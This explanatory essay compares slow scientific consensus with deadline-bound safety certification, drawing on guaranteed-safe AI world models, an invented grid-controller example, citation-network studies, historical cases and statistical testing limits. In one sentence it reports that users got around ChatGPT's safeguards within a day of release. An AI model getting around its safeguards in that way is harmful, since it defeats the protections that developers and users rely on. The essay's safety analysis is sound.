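# Scientific consensus takes decades and safety certification cannot wait: can AI-driven validation close the gap?

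## Scientific consensus, safety certification and AI-built world models

Scientific consensus is the agreement of a field's competent researchers, after independent scrutiny, that a claim is settled. Safety certification is a formal decision, made before a system is used, that it is safe enough for a stated purpose and setting. Both let people rely on things they have never examined, as most do when they accept relativity without working through the mathematics or board an aircraft without reading its test reports.

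Scientific consensus may take decades, but a safety certificate has to exist before a system goes into service, and AI developers now release new frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems of their day) every few weeks. The mismatch is sharpest for one AI safety proposal in which the certificate is a mathematical proof that depends on a world model, a mathematical description of how a system's actions affect its surroundings. AI systems can already draft world models, but a large one could be too long and intricate for any person to verify in full.

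| | Scientific consensus | Safety certification |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | No single body; researchers make up their minds separately | A named authority, which answers for the decision |
| When | Whenever serious objections run out | Before use, usually under pressure from a launch date |
| On what evidence | Whatever anyone has published, including failed attempts at refutation | Mostly the developer's own file, plus any tests the authority demands |
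| If the decision is wrong | Later researchers revise it, often after much wasted work | Users and bystanders may come to harm before anyone notices |

Most of the difficulty comes from the deadline. Scientists can leave a question open for as long as they disagree, but a regulator that leaves an application open has in effect refused it, and if the product was safe, people go without something useful. Regulators can act on partial evidence, for example by granting provisional approval, which allows a product to be used on condition that the developer gathers more evidence. Provisional approval depends on post-market surveillance, the systematic collection of evidence about harm after a product is in use. The developer may present its evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a given use.

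### Why people rely on what they cannot verify

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) observed that he believed many things without having the evidence for them, including that smoking causes lung cancer. He argued that such beliefs need not be irrational. Suppose person A has evidence for a claim and person B has none. If B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe the claim, then B is rational in believing it too.

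B's reasons for believing the claim are odd because they concern A, who has carried out a sustained and systematic inquiry and knows the subject. They do not strengthen the case for the claim itself. B may be unable to repeat the inquiry, judge its merits, or even understand why the evidence counts. Hardwig, who had struggled with freshman calculus, said he was in this position with relativity. He still thought the belief was rational, because otherwise people's beliefs would become less rational as their culture learned more, which he considered absurd.

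Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's main example is a 1983 particle-physics paper with 99 authors. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. Five groups then went through more than two million photographs and measured 300,000 interesting events to isolate 47 of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper was produced. Most of the theorists who might have to revise their theories in response could not have run the experiment. Hardwig concluded that either individuals can know things "vicariously" or the knower in such cases is the community rather than any single member.

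The argument has conditions that bear directly on certification. A chain of deference has to end with someone who holds the evidence. Deference also gives no guidance when experts disagree, so the outsider must then suspend belief or, where that is impossible, choose a belief by admittedly nonrational means. Bias also does more damage to outsiders than to insiders. Hardwig thought that peers would find out a biased researcher because they can test the argument themselves, whereas a layman can only accept or distrust it.

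A regulator assessing a new AI system is in nearly the same position as a layman, and cannot suspend belief for long. The people who know the system best work for the company that wants to sell it, and outside experts have had little time to examine it. If AI systems wrote the supporting model and other AI systems checked it, there may be no person who holds the evidence. Hardwig wrote about human experts, and his argument leaves open whether a machine could take their place.

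He also noted that scientists do not normally repeat each other's experiments unless the result is important and something about it seems "fishy". So an old result has not necessarily been checked closely.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed that safety-critical AI systems should carry quantitative guarantees in addition to being tested. They noted that aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices already face exceptionally rigorous certification, and argued that AI systems of comparable consequence should meet standards at least as strict. Testers can miss serious failures. OpenAI and others evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day.

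Their scheme has three parts. The world model predicts what would happen if the AI system produced a given output. The safety specification formally states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a guarantee, relative to the world model, that the AI system satisfies the specification. At best the guarantee is a formal proof. If a proof is not feasible, it may be an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that converges as the verifier uses more computation.

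A verifier needs a world model to assess the outcomes of a system's actions, which are what people care about. Without one, it can establish only how the system's outputs relate to its inputs, for instance that a controller never issues a command above a certain size. Whether a command injures anyone also depends on the world outside the controller. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification and to err on the side of caution where it can.

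A proof of safety therefore holds only relative to the world model. If the model omits or misdescribes something that matters, the system can be dangerous even when the proof contains no errors. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Ammann writes that as machines take over the search for proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". A regulator who accepts the proof has to trust the world model instead of trusting the AI system directly.

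Dalrymple and colleagues accept this, but reply that every approach to safety rests on beliefs about the world that may be wrong, and that a world model at least writes them down where others can challenge them. This is a good reply when people can read the model. Engineers have built models by hand for aircraft controllers. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that this will always be possible for anything entangled with human behaviour, economies or ecosystems, and they suggest that language models could write the world model as a probabilistic program, with varying degrees of human audit. They name predictive accuracy as a main challenge for that method. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) set out a related design, Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It also centres on a world model, which generates theories to explain data and assigns probabilities to them. *The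 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes verifiable models of how AI systems affect their environment as still challenging to construct.

Even accurate prediction would not be enough to establish safety. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, gives the example of a driving model that has learned that poor visibility goes with collisions. An engineer arguing that the vehicle is safe needs to know what happens when visibility deteriorates while the sensors are also failing. Answering that requires knowledge of causes, and of conditions that the training data may barely cover. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, also holds that predictive accuracy does not make a world model safe, since errors can also enter through observation, memory, evaluation or later updates.

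### An example: the grid controller

Suppose the operator of a regional electricity grid wants an automatic controller that, every five minutes, sets the output of power stations and batteries and decides which lines to switch in or out. An AI system writes the world model from the operator's engineering records. The model contains the equations of power flow, the topology (which lines join which substations), the behaviour of protective equipment, and the response of customers and rooftop solar panels to weather and disturbances. It has several hundred thousand lines of code. Human engineers write the safety specification, which requires that voltage and frequency stay within fixed limits and that the loss of any one line or generator never set off a chain of outages. Another AI system finds a proof that the controller meets the specification in every situation the world model allows. The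 developer submits the model, specification and proof to the regulator as its safety case.

Suppose the model contains one mistake. Its code treats home solar inverters, which connect rooftop panels to the grid, as staying connected through a brief drop in voltage, but many real ones disconnect. The proof remains valid because it concerns the grid in the model. On the real grid, a voltage drop disconnects thousands of small generators at once, a situation the proof never covered, and a city may lose power.

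This grid is invented, but researchers have worked on several of its parts. *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* (2026), a review, reports attempts to generate grid cases and dispatch models (which decide how much each power station produces) from plain-language requirements. It calls for checks on the models' equations, topology and solution procedure. Shamseldein (2026), in *Grid-Mind*, built a language-model agent that runs the simulations needed to assess a request to connect to the grid. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* project is developing a platform for training and testing AI controllers for flexible devices at the edge of the grid, and intends to connect it to ARIA's verification workflow. ARIA's programme still lists energy grids among its target applications, though its first focus is now cybersecurity.

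Engineers distinguish verification, which is checking that a system or proof meets a stated specification, from validation, which is checking that the specification and world model fit the real world and the real need. In the example, the grid controller passed verification, but the inverter assumption was a failure of validation.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple way to discount a proof for this sort of error. Let ε be the most that one is willing to put on the probability that the world model is wrong at any single step, and let the specification cover n steps. A controller with a perfect proof then satisfies the specification in the real world with probability at least

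(1 − ε)ⁿ

Making a decision every five minutes adds up to 105,120 decisions a year. If ε is one in a million, the guarantee for the year is about 90%. If ε is one in a hundred thousand, it is about 35%. These figures are lower bounds, since a wrong step need not cause an outage. The proof is the same in both cases, and only ε differs. Further proof cannot determine ε, so someone has to estimate it from evidence about the actual grid.

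### Which checks can go faster

How quickly that evidence can arrive depends on whether the check is limited by labour or by time. More or faster reviewers shorten a labour-limited check, such as reading a proof, comparing the model's equations with a textbook, or comparing its topology with the operator's register of lines. A time-limited check must wait for events in the world, such as delayed side effects or wear. Hiring more reviewers cannot show how the controller performs in next summer's heat, or with transformers that have aged for ten years under its switching pattern.

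The division only partly matches the one between verification and validation. Verification is limited almost entirely by labour, and AI systems suit it well. Ammann doubts that it will always be tractable to prove by conventional means that a neural network keeps a power grid stable, and proposes that AI systems instead search for compact certificates, which are hard to find but much easier to check. Labour is only part of what limits validation. A diligent reviewer might catch the inverter mistake in an afternoon if the manufacturer has published the settings and the reviewer thinks to look. If the settings on the installed devices differ from the published ones, the mistake may stay hidden until the voltage drops. Engineers can shorten some of these waits by staging a disturbance or testing equipment under accelerated wear, but they then need a reason to think that the test resembles the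 real event.

Robotics already has a version of this problem because language models write robot control programs, which have physical effects. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of that work, concludes that programs are becoming easy to write while trustworthy evidence about what they do remains hard to obtain. The evidence can also be wrong. The survey cites an analysis of failed robot runs in which about a quarter of the failures involved a success condition that the instruction never mentioned, or a test that contradicted the instruction. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then director of ARIA's programme, similarly explained its move towards software and firewalls partly by the need for earlier impact, because feedback loops in information technology are much faster.

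AI can speed up labour-limited checks, but extra checks add little if they repeat the same mistakes. Suppose two checkers each miss one flaw in a hundred. If their errors are independent, both miss the same flaw only once in ten thousand cases. If both were trained on the same data and learned from it that inverters stay connected, the second checker adds almost nothing. This is a common-cause error, a mistake that several checkers make because they share data, methods or assumptions. Human scientists make such errors too, and a field can hold a wrong view for a long time as a result. But a thousand copies of one AI model can agree within an hour, and their agreement may be little more evidence than one copy's answer.

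Some of the checks that take time can be done after release. Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitoring the running system for signs that the world model no longer matches the sensor data, as does Ammann. For the grid, this would help only if a safe backup controller were ready to take over, because an operator cannot simply switch off the controller when the grid is in trouble. The public would also bear some of the risk while evidence is gathered, as it does under provisional approval.

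Suppose AI makes the labour-limited checks fast, so that on release day the grid regulator has a verified proof and a world model that thousands of AI reviewers have read line by line. How much of what a scientific consensus would have provided is still missing? That depends partly on how much of the decades before a consensus goes into work that more people could finish sooner, and how much goes into waiting for real-world evidence.

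## How long scientific agreement has taken: citation studies and historical cases

A scientific field has no official date of agreement, so anyone measuring how long agreement takes has to choose one, and the choice can change the answer by a decade. *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*, by Oreskes, mentions three possible dates for agreement on human-caused climate change. In 1995 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, found strong evidence of human influence. *Discover* magazine listed the emergence of a consensus among the top science stories of 2004. The IPCC used much firmer language in 2007.

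### Dating agreement from citations

Shwed and Bearman (2010), in *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation*, proposed a way of dating consensus that needs no expert judgement. They started from the sociologist Bruno Latour's image of a settled fact as a black box, which researchers use without looking inside. While a claim is in dispute, the papers about it should fall into groups that mostly cite their own members. As agreement forms, those divisions should matter less to the shape of the whole citation network. The procedure has five steps:

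1. Choose a claim and collect the papers on it with a keyword search. For ultraviolet light and cancer, the search paired words such as "solar" and "tanning" with words such as "melanoma".
2. Link each paper to the papers it cites.
3. Split the literature into overlapping periods. The typical age of a cited reference sets the length of each period, so that it takes in the work researchers were still using.
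4. For each period, let an algorithm sort the papers into communities, which are groups that cite one another more than they cite outsiders. Then calculate how sharp the division is, a score called modularity.
5. Adjust the score for the number of papers, because modularity depends on the size of the network, and plot it over time. A score that falls and stays low indicates consensus.

Modularity, in its usual form, compares the citations inside communities with the number that chance alone would put there:

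Q = Σ [ L/m − (d/2m)² ]

The sum runs over the communities. m is the number of citations in the whole network, L is the number that begin and end inside a given community, and d is the number of citations that community's papers make plus the number they receive. Suppose a field has two camps of equal size. If neither cites the other, Q is 0.5. If 70% of citations stay within a camp, Q is 0.2. If only half do, Q is zero, because papers cite the other camp as often as their own.

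Shwed and Bearman tried the method on six claims that scientists now treat as facts, according to the project report on Grantome, a database of research grants. They also tried it on two questions that were publicly contested at the time, whether mobile phones cause cancer and whether vaccines cause autism. *Symmetry Is Beautiful* (Shwed and Bearman, 2012), a later reply to critics, describes three patterns. In a spiral, researchers answer a question quickly and move on to new ones that the answer raises. In a cycle, they keep returning to the old question. In a flat pattern, they keep answering outside critics whose objections have no scientific bearing.

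The table gives the results for the cases they named. The comparisons with official statements come from a summary in *Scientific consensus, the law, and same sex parenting outcomes* (adams and Light, 2015).

| Question | Pattern in the citations | Official statements |
|---|---|---|
| Does smoking cause cancer? | Cyclical in the 1950s, with new divisions in the 1970s | US Surgeon General's report of 1964, before the network had settled |
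| Does ultraviolet light cause cancer? | Early division, a steep fall, then lasting low modularity | International Agency for Research on Cancer, 1997, just after the steep fall |
| Are humans changing the climate? | Spiral | IPCC reports of 1995, just after the steep fall, and 2007, well after the network had settled |
| Does coffee cause cancer? | Researchers accepted that it does not, with no real contest | None compared |
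| Do vaccines cause autism? | Flat | None compared |
| Do mobile phones cause cancer? | Still contested in 2010 | None compared |

A regulator who had waited for the citation network to settle would have acted on smoking later than the Surgeon General did. The tobacco industry caused some of the delay deliberately. Trinity College's *Fake News* describes how the heads of most of the big American cigarette companies met in New York in December 1953 and turned to a public-relations firm, which planned a campaign to cast doubt on the cancer findings.

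The rise in modularity in the 1970s probably reflects new research more than renewed doubt that smoking causes lung cancer, though someone reading only the graph could easily mistake one for the other. Several expert groups had long since concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, but scientists were working with the tobacco industry on a less harmful cigarette. Shwed (2015), in *Robust Science*, found that this work led them toward discovering the dangers of passive smoking.

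### An application with a deadline

In 2013, while the US Supreme Court was considering two cases on same-sex marriage, Justice Scalia said during oral argument that sociologists disagreed considerably about how children of same-sex couples fare. The American Sociological Association had told the court that the parents' sex made no difference to a child's wellbeing. To find out who had described the field correctly, adams and Light applied the citation method to about 19,400 publications that had appeared by March 2013.

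Adams and Light found strong divisions until the mid-1980s, a sharp decline over the following decade, and low modularity ever since. Their keyword search had brought in irrelevant papers, including twin studies that compared siblings of the same sex, so they repeated the analysis on three smaller networks of 523, 1,667 and 2,912 publications, built outwards from the references in the court briefs and a statement in the journal *Pediatrics*. All three had the same general shape, but consensus appeared to arrive later in the networks that stayed closer to the core references. Even for the full analysis, Adams and Light give two dates for the consensus, early in the twenty-first century in their introduction and some time after the mid-1990s in their results.

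Modularity can indicate that a field agrees but not what it agrees on, so Adams and Light also read the most-cited tenth of the papers from four periods. Those from the period ending in 1985 reported mixed results, mostly from interviews with small samples. By 1990 researchers were comparing lesbian mothers with other single parents, to separate the effect of the mother's sexuality from the effect of a family break-up, and were beginning to find no difference. That there was no difference was the dominant conclusion in the papers from the periods ending in 2000 and 2010.

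Two critics, Mark Regnerus and Loren Marks, had argued that it was too early to claim a consensus because few of the studies used representative samples. In Adams and Light's view, the critics accept that researchers agreed and dispute only whether they had good enough grounds. Adams and Light also cite a reanalysis of Regnerus's own survey data that supported the majority view. A court or regulator still needs to assess the quality of the evidence separately, because the citation network would look the same if the whole field had relied on poor samples.

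### What citations miss

A citation may endorse a paper or attack it, and the method counts both the same way. Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark (2012), in *Detecting Communities through Network Data*, showed that a small proportion of negative citations is enough to change the communities considerably. They also argued that the communities are often specialised subfields rather than rival camps, and that researchers who don't cite each other need not disagree. Shwed and Bearman replied that the critics had misunderstood the role of the communities, and that sorting citations into positive and negative would require expert judgement, which they had set out to avoid.

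Research on HIV and AIDS gives some support to the critics. *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields* tracked articles in two journals from 1988 to 2008, linking articles that shared references. Very few researchers doubted that HIV causes AIDS during those two decades, yet modularity generally rose, probably because the field was becoming more specialised. Modularity then dropped abruptly when the journals began to label articles by discipline, which is unlikely to have made scientists agree more.

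*Modularity maximization considered harmful* also explains that algorithms that search for the highest-modularity division tend to find communities even in random networks. This spurious modularity is higher when each paper has fewer links, so modularity can fall when researchers begin to cite more of each other's papers, even if no one has changed their mind.

Other studies have looked for agreement or disagreement in the wording of papers. *Investigating disagreement in the scientific literature* (Lamers, Boyack and colleagues, 2021) searched more than four million articles for phrases that signal a dispute, and found the most disagreement in the social sciences and humanities and the least in mathematics and computer science. Disputes hardly affected citation counts. In the year after an article first featured in a disagreement, it received 3.03 citations on average, against an expected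 3.08. *Conceptual structure and the growth of scientific knowledge* (Kedrick, Levitskaya and Funk, 2022) counted words of agreement in physics abstracts and found more of them in subfields whose concepts formed fewer separate clusters. However, one of its examples is a simulation in "excellent agreement" with an experiment, which is different from physicists agreeing with one another.

These methods cannot detect doubters who publish nothing, whether because they lack funds, fear for their careers or have lost interest. They also cannot distinguish a field that has found the truth from one that shares a mistake. And they need published papers to analyze. Papers on same-sex parents were so scarce before 1970 that adams and Light left them out of the main analysis. When a regulator has to decide about a new AI-built world model, there may be no independent papers about it.

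### Slow cases and fast ones

Individual histories show more clearly than citation graphs how the time was spent. The dates below are conventional, and a historian could reasonably move those for the slower cases by a few years.

| Claim | First claim | Decisive evidence | General acceptance or rejection | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continents drift | 1912 | 1963–66, magnetic stripes on the sea floor | Accepted about 1967–68 | About 55 years |
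| Bacteria cause most stomach and duodenal ulcers | 1983 | 1988 to early 1990s, trials of antibiotics | Accepted about 1994 | About 11 years |
| Industrial gases cause an ozone hole over Antarctica | 1985 | 1987, measurements from aircraft | Accepted about 1988 | About 3 years |
| Neutrinos travel faster than light | September 2011 | February–March 2012, a faulty cable and a rival measurement | Rejected by June 2012 | About 9 months |
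| LK-99 is a room-temperature superconductor | July 2023 | August 2023, tests of purer samples | Rejected by mid-August 2023 | About 4 weeks |

Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, cited matching coastlines, fossils and rocks as evidence that the continents had drifted apart. He had no plausible force that could move them, and many geologists, particularly in America, dismissed the idea. Agreement took half a century largely because the decisive evidence lay under the oceans, and hardly anyone could collect it before the 1950s, when ships began to tow magnetometers over large areas. Other researchers had to date lava flows to learn when the Earth's magnetic field had reversed. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews proposed that new sea floor records those reversals in stripes as it spreads from mid-ocean ridges. Lawrence Morley had the same idea, but two journals rejected his paper.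 By 1966 a survey in the South Pacific had found a strikingly symmetrical pattern of stripes, and most geophysicists accepted continental drift within about two years.

Around forty of the fifty-five years therefore passed before the instruments and surveys existed, and scientists spent most of the remaining years using them. Resistance delayed agreement by perhaps a couple of years after the evidence had been gathered. It may also have discouraged people from looking for evidence earlier, though navies paid for much of the ocean survey work for their own reasons.

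Resistance played a larger part in the ulcer case. In 1954 the American doctor Eddy Palmer reported that he had found no bacteria in stomach biopsies from more than a thousand patients. He had used a stain that shows them poorly, but his result helped persuade doctors that the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in. The Australian pathologist Robin Warren noticed bacteria there in 1979. He and Barry Marshall first grew them in 1982, after a culture had sat in the incubator over the Easter holiday, and in 1983 they suggested a link with ulcers. Colleagues reasonably objected that bacteria might settle in tissue that was already damaged. Marshall drank a culture in 1984 and developed an inflamed stomach, but no ulcer.

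Treatment trials answered the objection. In a trial that Marshall and colleagues published in 1988, ulcers returned within a year in 84% of patients whose infection persisted and 21% of those whose infection cleared. Other groups obtained similar results, and in 1994 an expert panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients. Such a trial takes at least a year because researchers have to see whether the ulcers return. Recruiting patients and repeating the trial elsewhere might extend the necessary time to four or five years. For much of the remaining time, researchers were persuading others that the trials were worth running and then that the results were right.

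Scientists agreed quickly about the ozone hole, partly because others had already done the slow work. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone. Agreement took 14 years from that warning. In 1985, three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by more than a third, drawing on measurements going back to the 1950s. NASA scientists soon found the same loss in their satellite data, where their software had flagged the very low readings as probable errors.

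Scientists still had to find the cause of the hole, which they could study only during the Antarctic spring. An expedition went in 1986, and in 1987 scientists used aircraft to take measurements inside the hole. They found little ozone where there was plenty of chlorine monoxide, which forms when CFCs break down. Governments acted on incomplete evidence when they signed the Montreal Protocol, which restricted CFCs, on 16 September 1987, two weeks before the scientists announced those findings. They strengthened the treaty later.

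Most physicists assumed from the start that the neutrino result was a mistake, so the nine months were spent finding the error. The OPERA experiment in Italy had timed neutrinos from CERN, a laboratory 730 kilometres away near Geneva, and they seemed to arrive about 60 billionths of a second sooner than light would have. In November 2011 the team repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses, which ruled out one kind of mistake. They got the same answer because both measurements relied on the same faulty timing system. In February 2012 the team reported a badly connected fibre-optic cable. A separate experiment in the same laboratory found a normal speed in March, and by June four experiments there, including OPERA, agreed.

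A South Korean group claimed that LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, conducted electricity without resistance at room temperature and ordinary pressure. The ingredients were common and the recipe took only a few days in a furnace, so laboratories around the world tried it at once. Theoretical calculations appeared within about ten days, and many people online thought they supported the claim. Experimenters then traced the sudden drop in resistance to an impurity, copper sulphide, and the partial levitation in the videos to ordinary magnetism. In mid-August a group in Stuttgart reported that pure crystals of the compound were insulators.

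### Why famous cases mislead

In both of the very fast cases, scientists rejected a false claim. Finding a fault in one striking result is usually quicker than establishing that something holds in general, and showing that a system is safe resembles the second task. The ozone hole was the only one of the five cases in which scientists quickly accepted a claim, and that claim drew on decades of records.

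The slow cases are also unrepresentative because people retell the story of Wegener, who was largely right and had to wait, and forget the many unpopular theories that were wrong. According to Scientific American, Thomas Kuhn's 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* helped to fix the image of rebels overcoming furious resistance. *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus*, a 2017 Slate Star Codex blog post, checked the first ten names on a popular list of scientists who were supposedly ridiculed by colleagues and later vindicated, and found the list largely unconvincing. One was Svante Arrhenius, whose university barely passed his thesis on charged particles in solutions. According to the post, leading chemists competed to work with him, and one travelled to Uppsala to recruit him. He was a professor about ten years after presenting the thesis and won a Nobel Prize ten years after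 that.

The evidence also excludes all errors that scientists still accept. No one can say how long those will take to correct, and leaving them out makes science look quicker to correct itself than it is.

### How long errors stay in print

Retractions provide more systematic data, though on a narrower question. *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?* (Steen, Casadevall and Fang, 2013) examined 2,047 retracted articles in the biomedical database PubMed. Journals took an average of 33 months to retract them. The average was about 50 months for articles published up to 2002 and 24 months for later ones. Some of this difference is an artefact, because a 2013 study could not include an article published in 2010 but retracted in 2020. Journals may well have become faster too.

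The figures also cover only retracted papers. The same three researchers reported in 2012, in *Misconduct Accounts for the Majority of Retracted Scientific Publications*, that about two-thirds of these retractions were due to misconduct and about a fifth to honest error. Many ordinary errors never lead to a retraction, because later researchers stop relying on the paper.

Scientists can also reject a claim long before a journal withdraws it. In February 1998, *The Lancet* published a paper by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues that linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. By 2002, Danish researchers had followed more than half a million children and found no link. *The Lancet* retracted the paper in February 2010, twelve years after publication and just over seven after the Danish study. An AI reviewer that learned from the published record which findings were reliable, without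 checking for later refutations, could have treated the paper as sound for most of that time.

### What AI could have shortened

In several of these cases, the evidence was available before anyone used it properly. The British Antarctic team had a backlog of ozone readings to process, and NASA had low readings that needed rechecking. A capable AI system might have found the ozone hole in the same data a year or more earlier. For ulcers, it could have searched old reports of stomach bacteria, some from the nineteenth century, and identified the weakness of Palmer's stain. The OPERA team's mistake was also partly detectable in existing data. Cosmic-ray particles had passed through both OPERA and a neighbouring detector for years, and in 2012 physicists compared the two sets of timings and found that OPERA's clock had shifted by roughly the size of the anomaly. An AI system could have made that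 comparison within days of the announcement, if someone had thought to ask and both teams had shared their data.

It is harder to judge whether AI would reduce resistance to new claims. An AI reviewer with no career invested in the acid theory of ulcers might have taken Warren and Marshall more seriously. But an AI system trained on the medical textbooks of 1980 would have learned that bacteria could not survive in the stomach, and might have rejected their claim. Resistance can also be useful. Physicists were right to resist OPERA's result, and the objection that bacteria might only colonise existing ulcers led to better trials.

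AI could have done least to shorten the waits for physical events. In 1930, reasoning alone could not have produced a magnetic map of the Pacific floor, although better planning might have sent the ships out sooner. Faster analysis does not make an ulcer that will return in ten months return any earlier, and data from the Antarctic spring can be collected only once a year. The theoretical calculations for LK-99 came quickly but settled nothing, because they described an idealised crystal and the question was what the Korean samples contained.

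If the operator's logs already include a voltage drop during which home solar panels disconnected, an AI system could use them to find the inverter mistake in the grid controller's world model. The NASA scientists found the ozone hole in their own archive in much the same way.

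## How much testing a safety claim needs: statistical limits

Old records can reveal a mistake only if someone wrote down its effects. A new system has no such records, so its developer has to create them by running the system, and has to run it longer when the failures that matter are rarer.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system performs n independent tasks, and let p be the probability that it fails on any one of them. The probability that it completes them all without failing is

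(1 − p)ⁿ

Statisticians conventionally rule out any value of p that would have produced so clean a record less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives is the one for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, after n independent trials without failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. To claim fewer than one failure in a thousand, a developer needs about 3,000 trials without failure. If the system fails once during the test, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the developer needs nearly 60% more trials to make the same claim.

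As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the bound means that if the true rate were above it, a clean record would have had at most a 5% chance of occurring. It does not mean that the system has a 95% chance of being safe. The same record gives the same bound whether the system was designed carefully or carelessly.

The rule applies to hours as well as tasks. Civil aviation regulators want each critical airliner system to fail catastrophically less than once per billion hours. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years on one unit. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even a system that just met this target would have about a one-in-ten chance of failing catastrophically at least once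 in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

### Software for aircraft

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli used a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that if a system just met this target, testers would wait an average of 1,141,550 years to see one failure with a single copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. They assumed a constant failure rate and real operating conditions, and thought budgets would rarely cover more than ten copies.

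Butler and Finelli found that the wait may be manageable if a system receives inputs only occasionally and testers can run each one much faster than real time. At a tenth of a second per test, a system with one input a day needs 16 months of testing, but one with ten inputs a second still needs more than a million years. They set this exception aside because flight-control software takes at least ten inputs a second.

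The grid controller is slower, making one decision every five minutes. A simulator that took a tenth of a second per decision could cover 3 billion simulated hours in 114 years on one computer, or in about six weeks on a thousand. But a simulator that uses the AI-written world model contains the same inverter mistake, so the controller could pass all 36 billion simulated decisions and still black out a city. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote more generally in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a review of the debate twenty years on, that cheap computing has made very extensive testing feasible, and that the doubt is now about whether the simulated surroundings are accurate and whether each answer is judged correctly.

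As developers find and fix faults, further testing tends to improve reliability more slowly, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early and the rare ones remain. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a command-and-control system, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

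Redundancy doesn't remove the difficulty either. Three separately written programs could vote on each output, so that the system fails only when at least two are wrong together. Butler and Finelli supposed that each program runs once a second and fails once in a million executions. If the failures are independent, the system fails about once in 100 million hours, but if they aren't, it could fail as often as once in a hundred hours. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already run 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for every programmer to handle. Testers can't easily check for independence, because if two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing will probably not show it.

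Littlewood and Strigini concluded that engineers should, where possible, design the rest of the system so that it doesn't need such extreme reliability from its software. They cite draft guidance for British nuclear plants, under which assessors would never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, a developer could support that figure with about 30,000 demands handled without a failure. The plant then needs separate protective equipment to reduce the overall risk.

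### Self-driving cars

Crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that their death rate is as low or lower. The times in the table assume 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, and all the claims are at 95% confidence.

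| Event | To show that the rate is no higher than for human drivers, given a test with no such events | To measure the rate to within 20%, if it is about the human rate | To show that the rate is 20% lower than for human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 275 million miles; 12.5 years | 8.8 billion miles; 400 years | 11 billion miles; 500 years |
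| Reported injuries | 3.9 million miles; 2 months | 125 million miles; 5.7 years | 161 million miles; 7.3 years |
| Reported crashes | 1.6 million miles; 1 month | 51 million miles; 2.3 years | 65 million miles; 3 years |

The figure of 275 million miles comes from applying the rule of three to the human death rate. Even these figures are optimistic, as Kalra and Paddock acknowledge, because they treat the human rate as known and fixed. That rate had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994.

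Crashes are common enough to test for, but estimating deaths from them works only if the same proportion of crashes is fatal as with human drivers. That is doubtful for a machine that makes different mistakes.

Robotaxi companies now run fleets far larger than 100 cars, and 2,500 cars would cover 275 million miles in six months. But those cars carry passengers through ordinary traffic, so a fleet that large produces evidence after approval, when a failure can already kill people. Rare side effects of medicines are also often found after approval.

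### Using evidence from before the test

Unlike the rule of three, Bayesian inference takes into account what people knew before testing began. An assessor states how probable each possible failure rate is before the test (the prior), then uses Bayes' theorem to update these probabilities with the test results.

Littlewood and Strigini used this approach to show how much the conclusion depends on the prior. On their assumptions, an assessor who starts with no relevant beliefs and sees a system run for t hours without failing should give it an even chance of running for another t hours. To conclude after a thousand hours without failure that a system has an even chance of lasting a million hours, the assessor must have believed beforehand that the chance was almost even. In one of their examples the prior figure was 46%, so the thousand hours of testing raised it by four percentage points.

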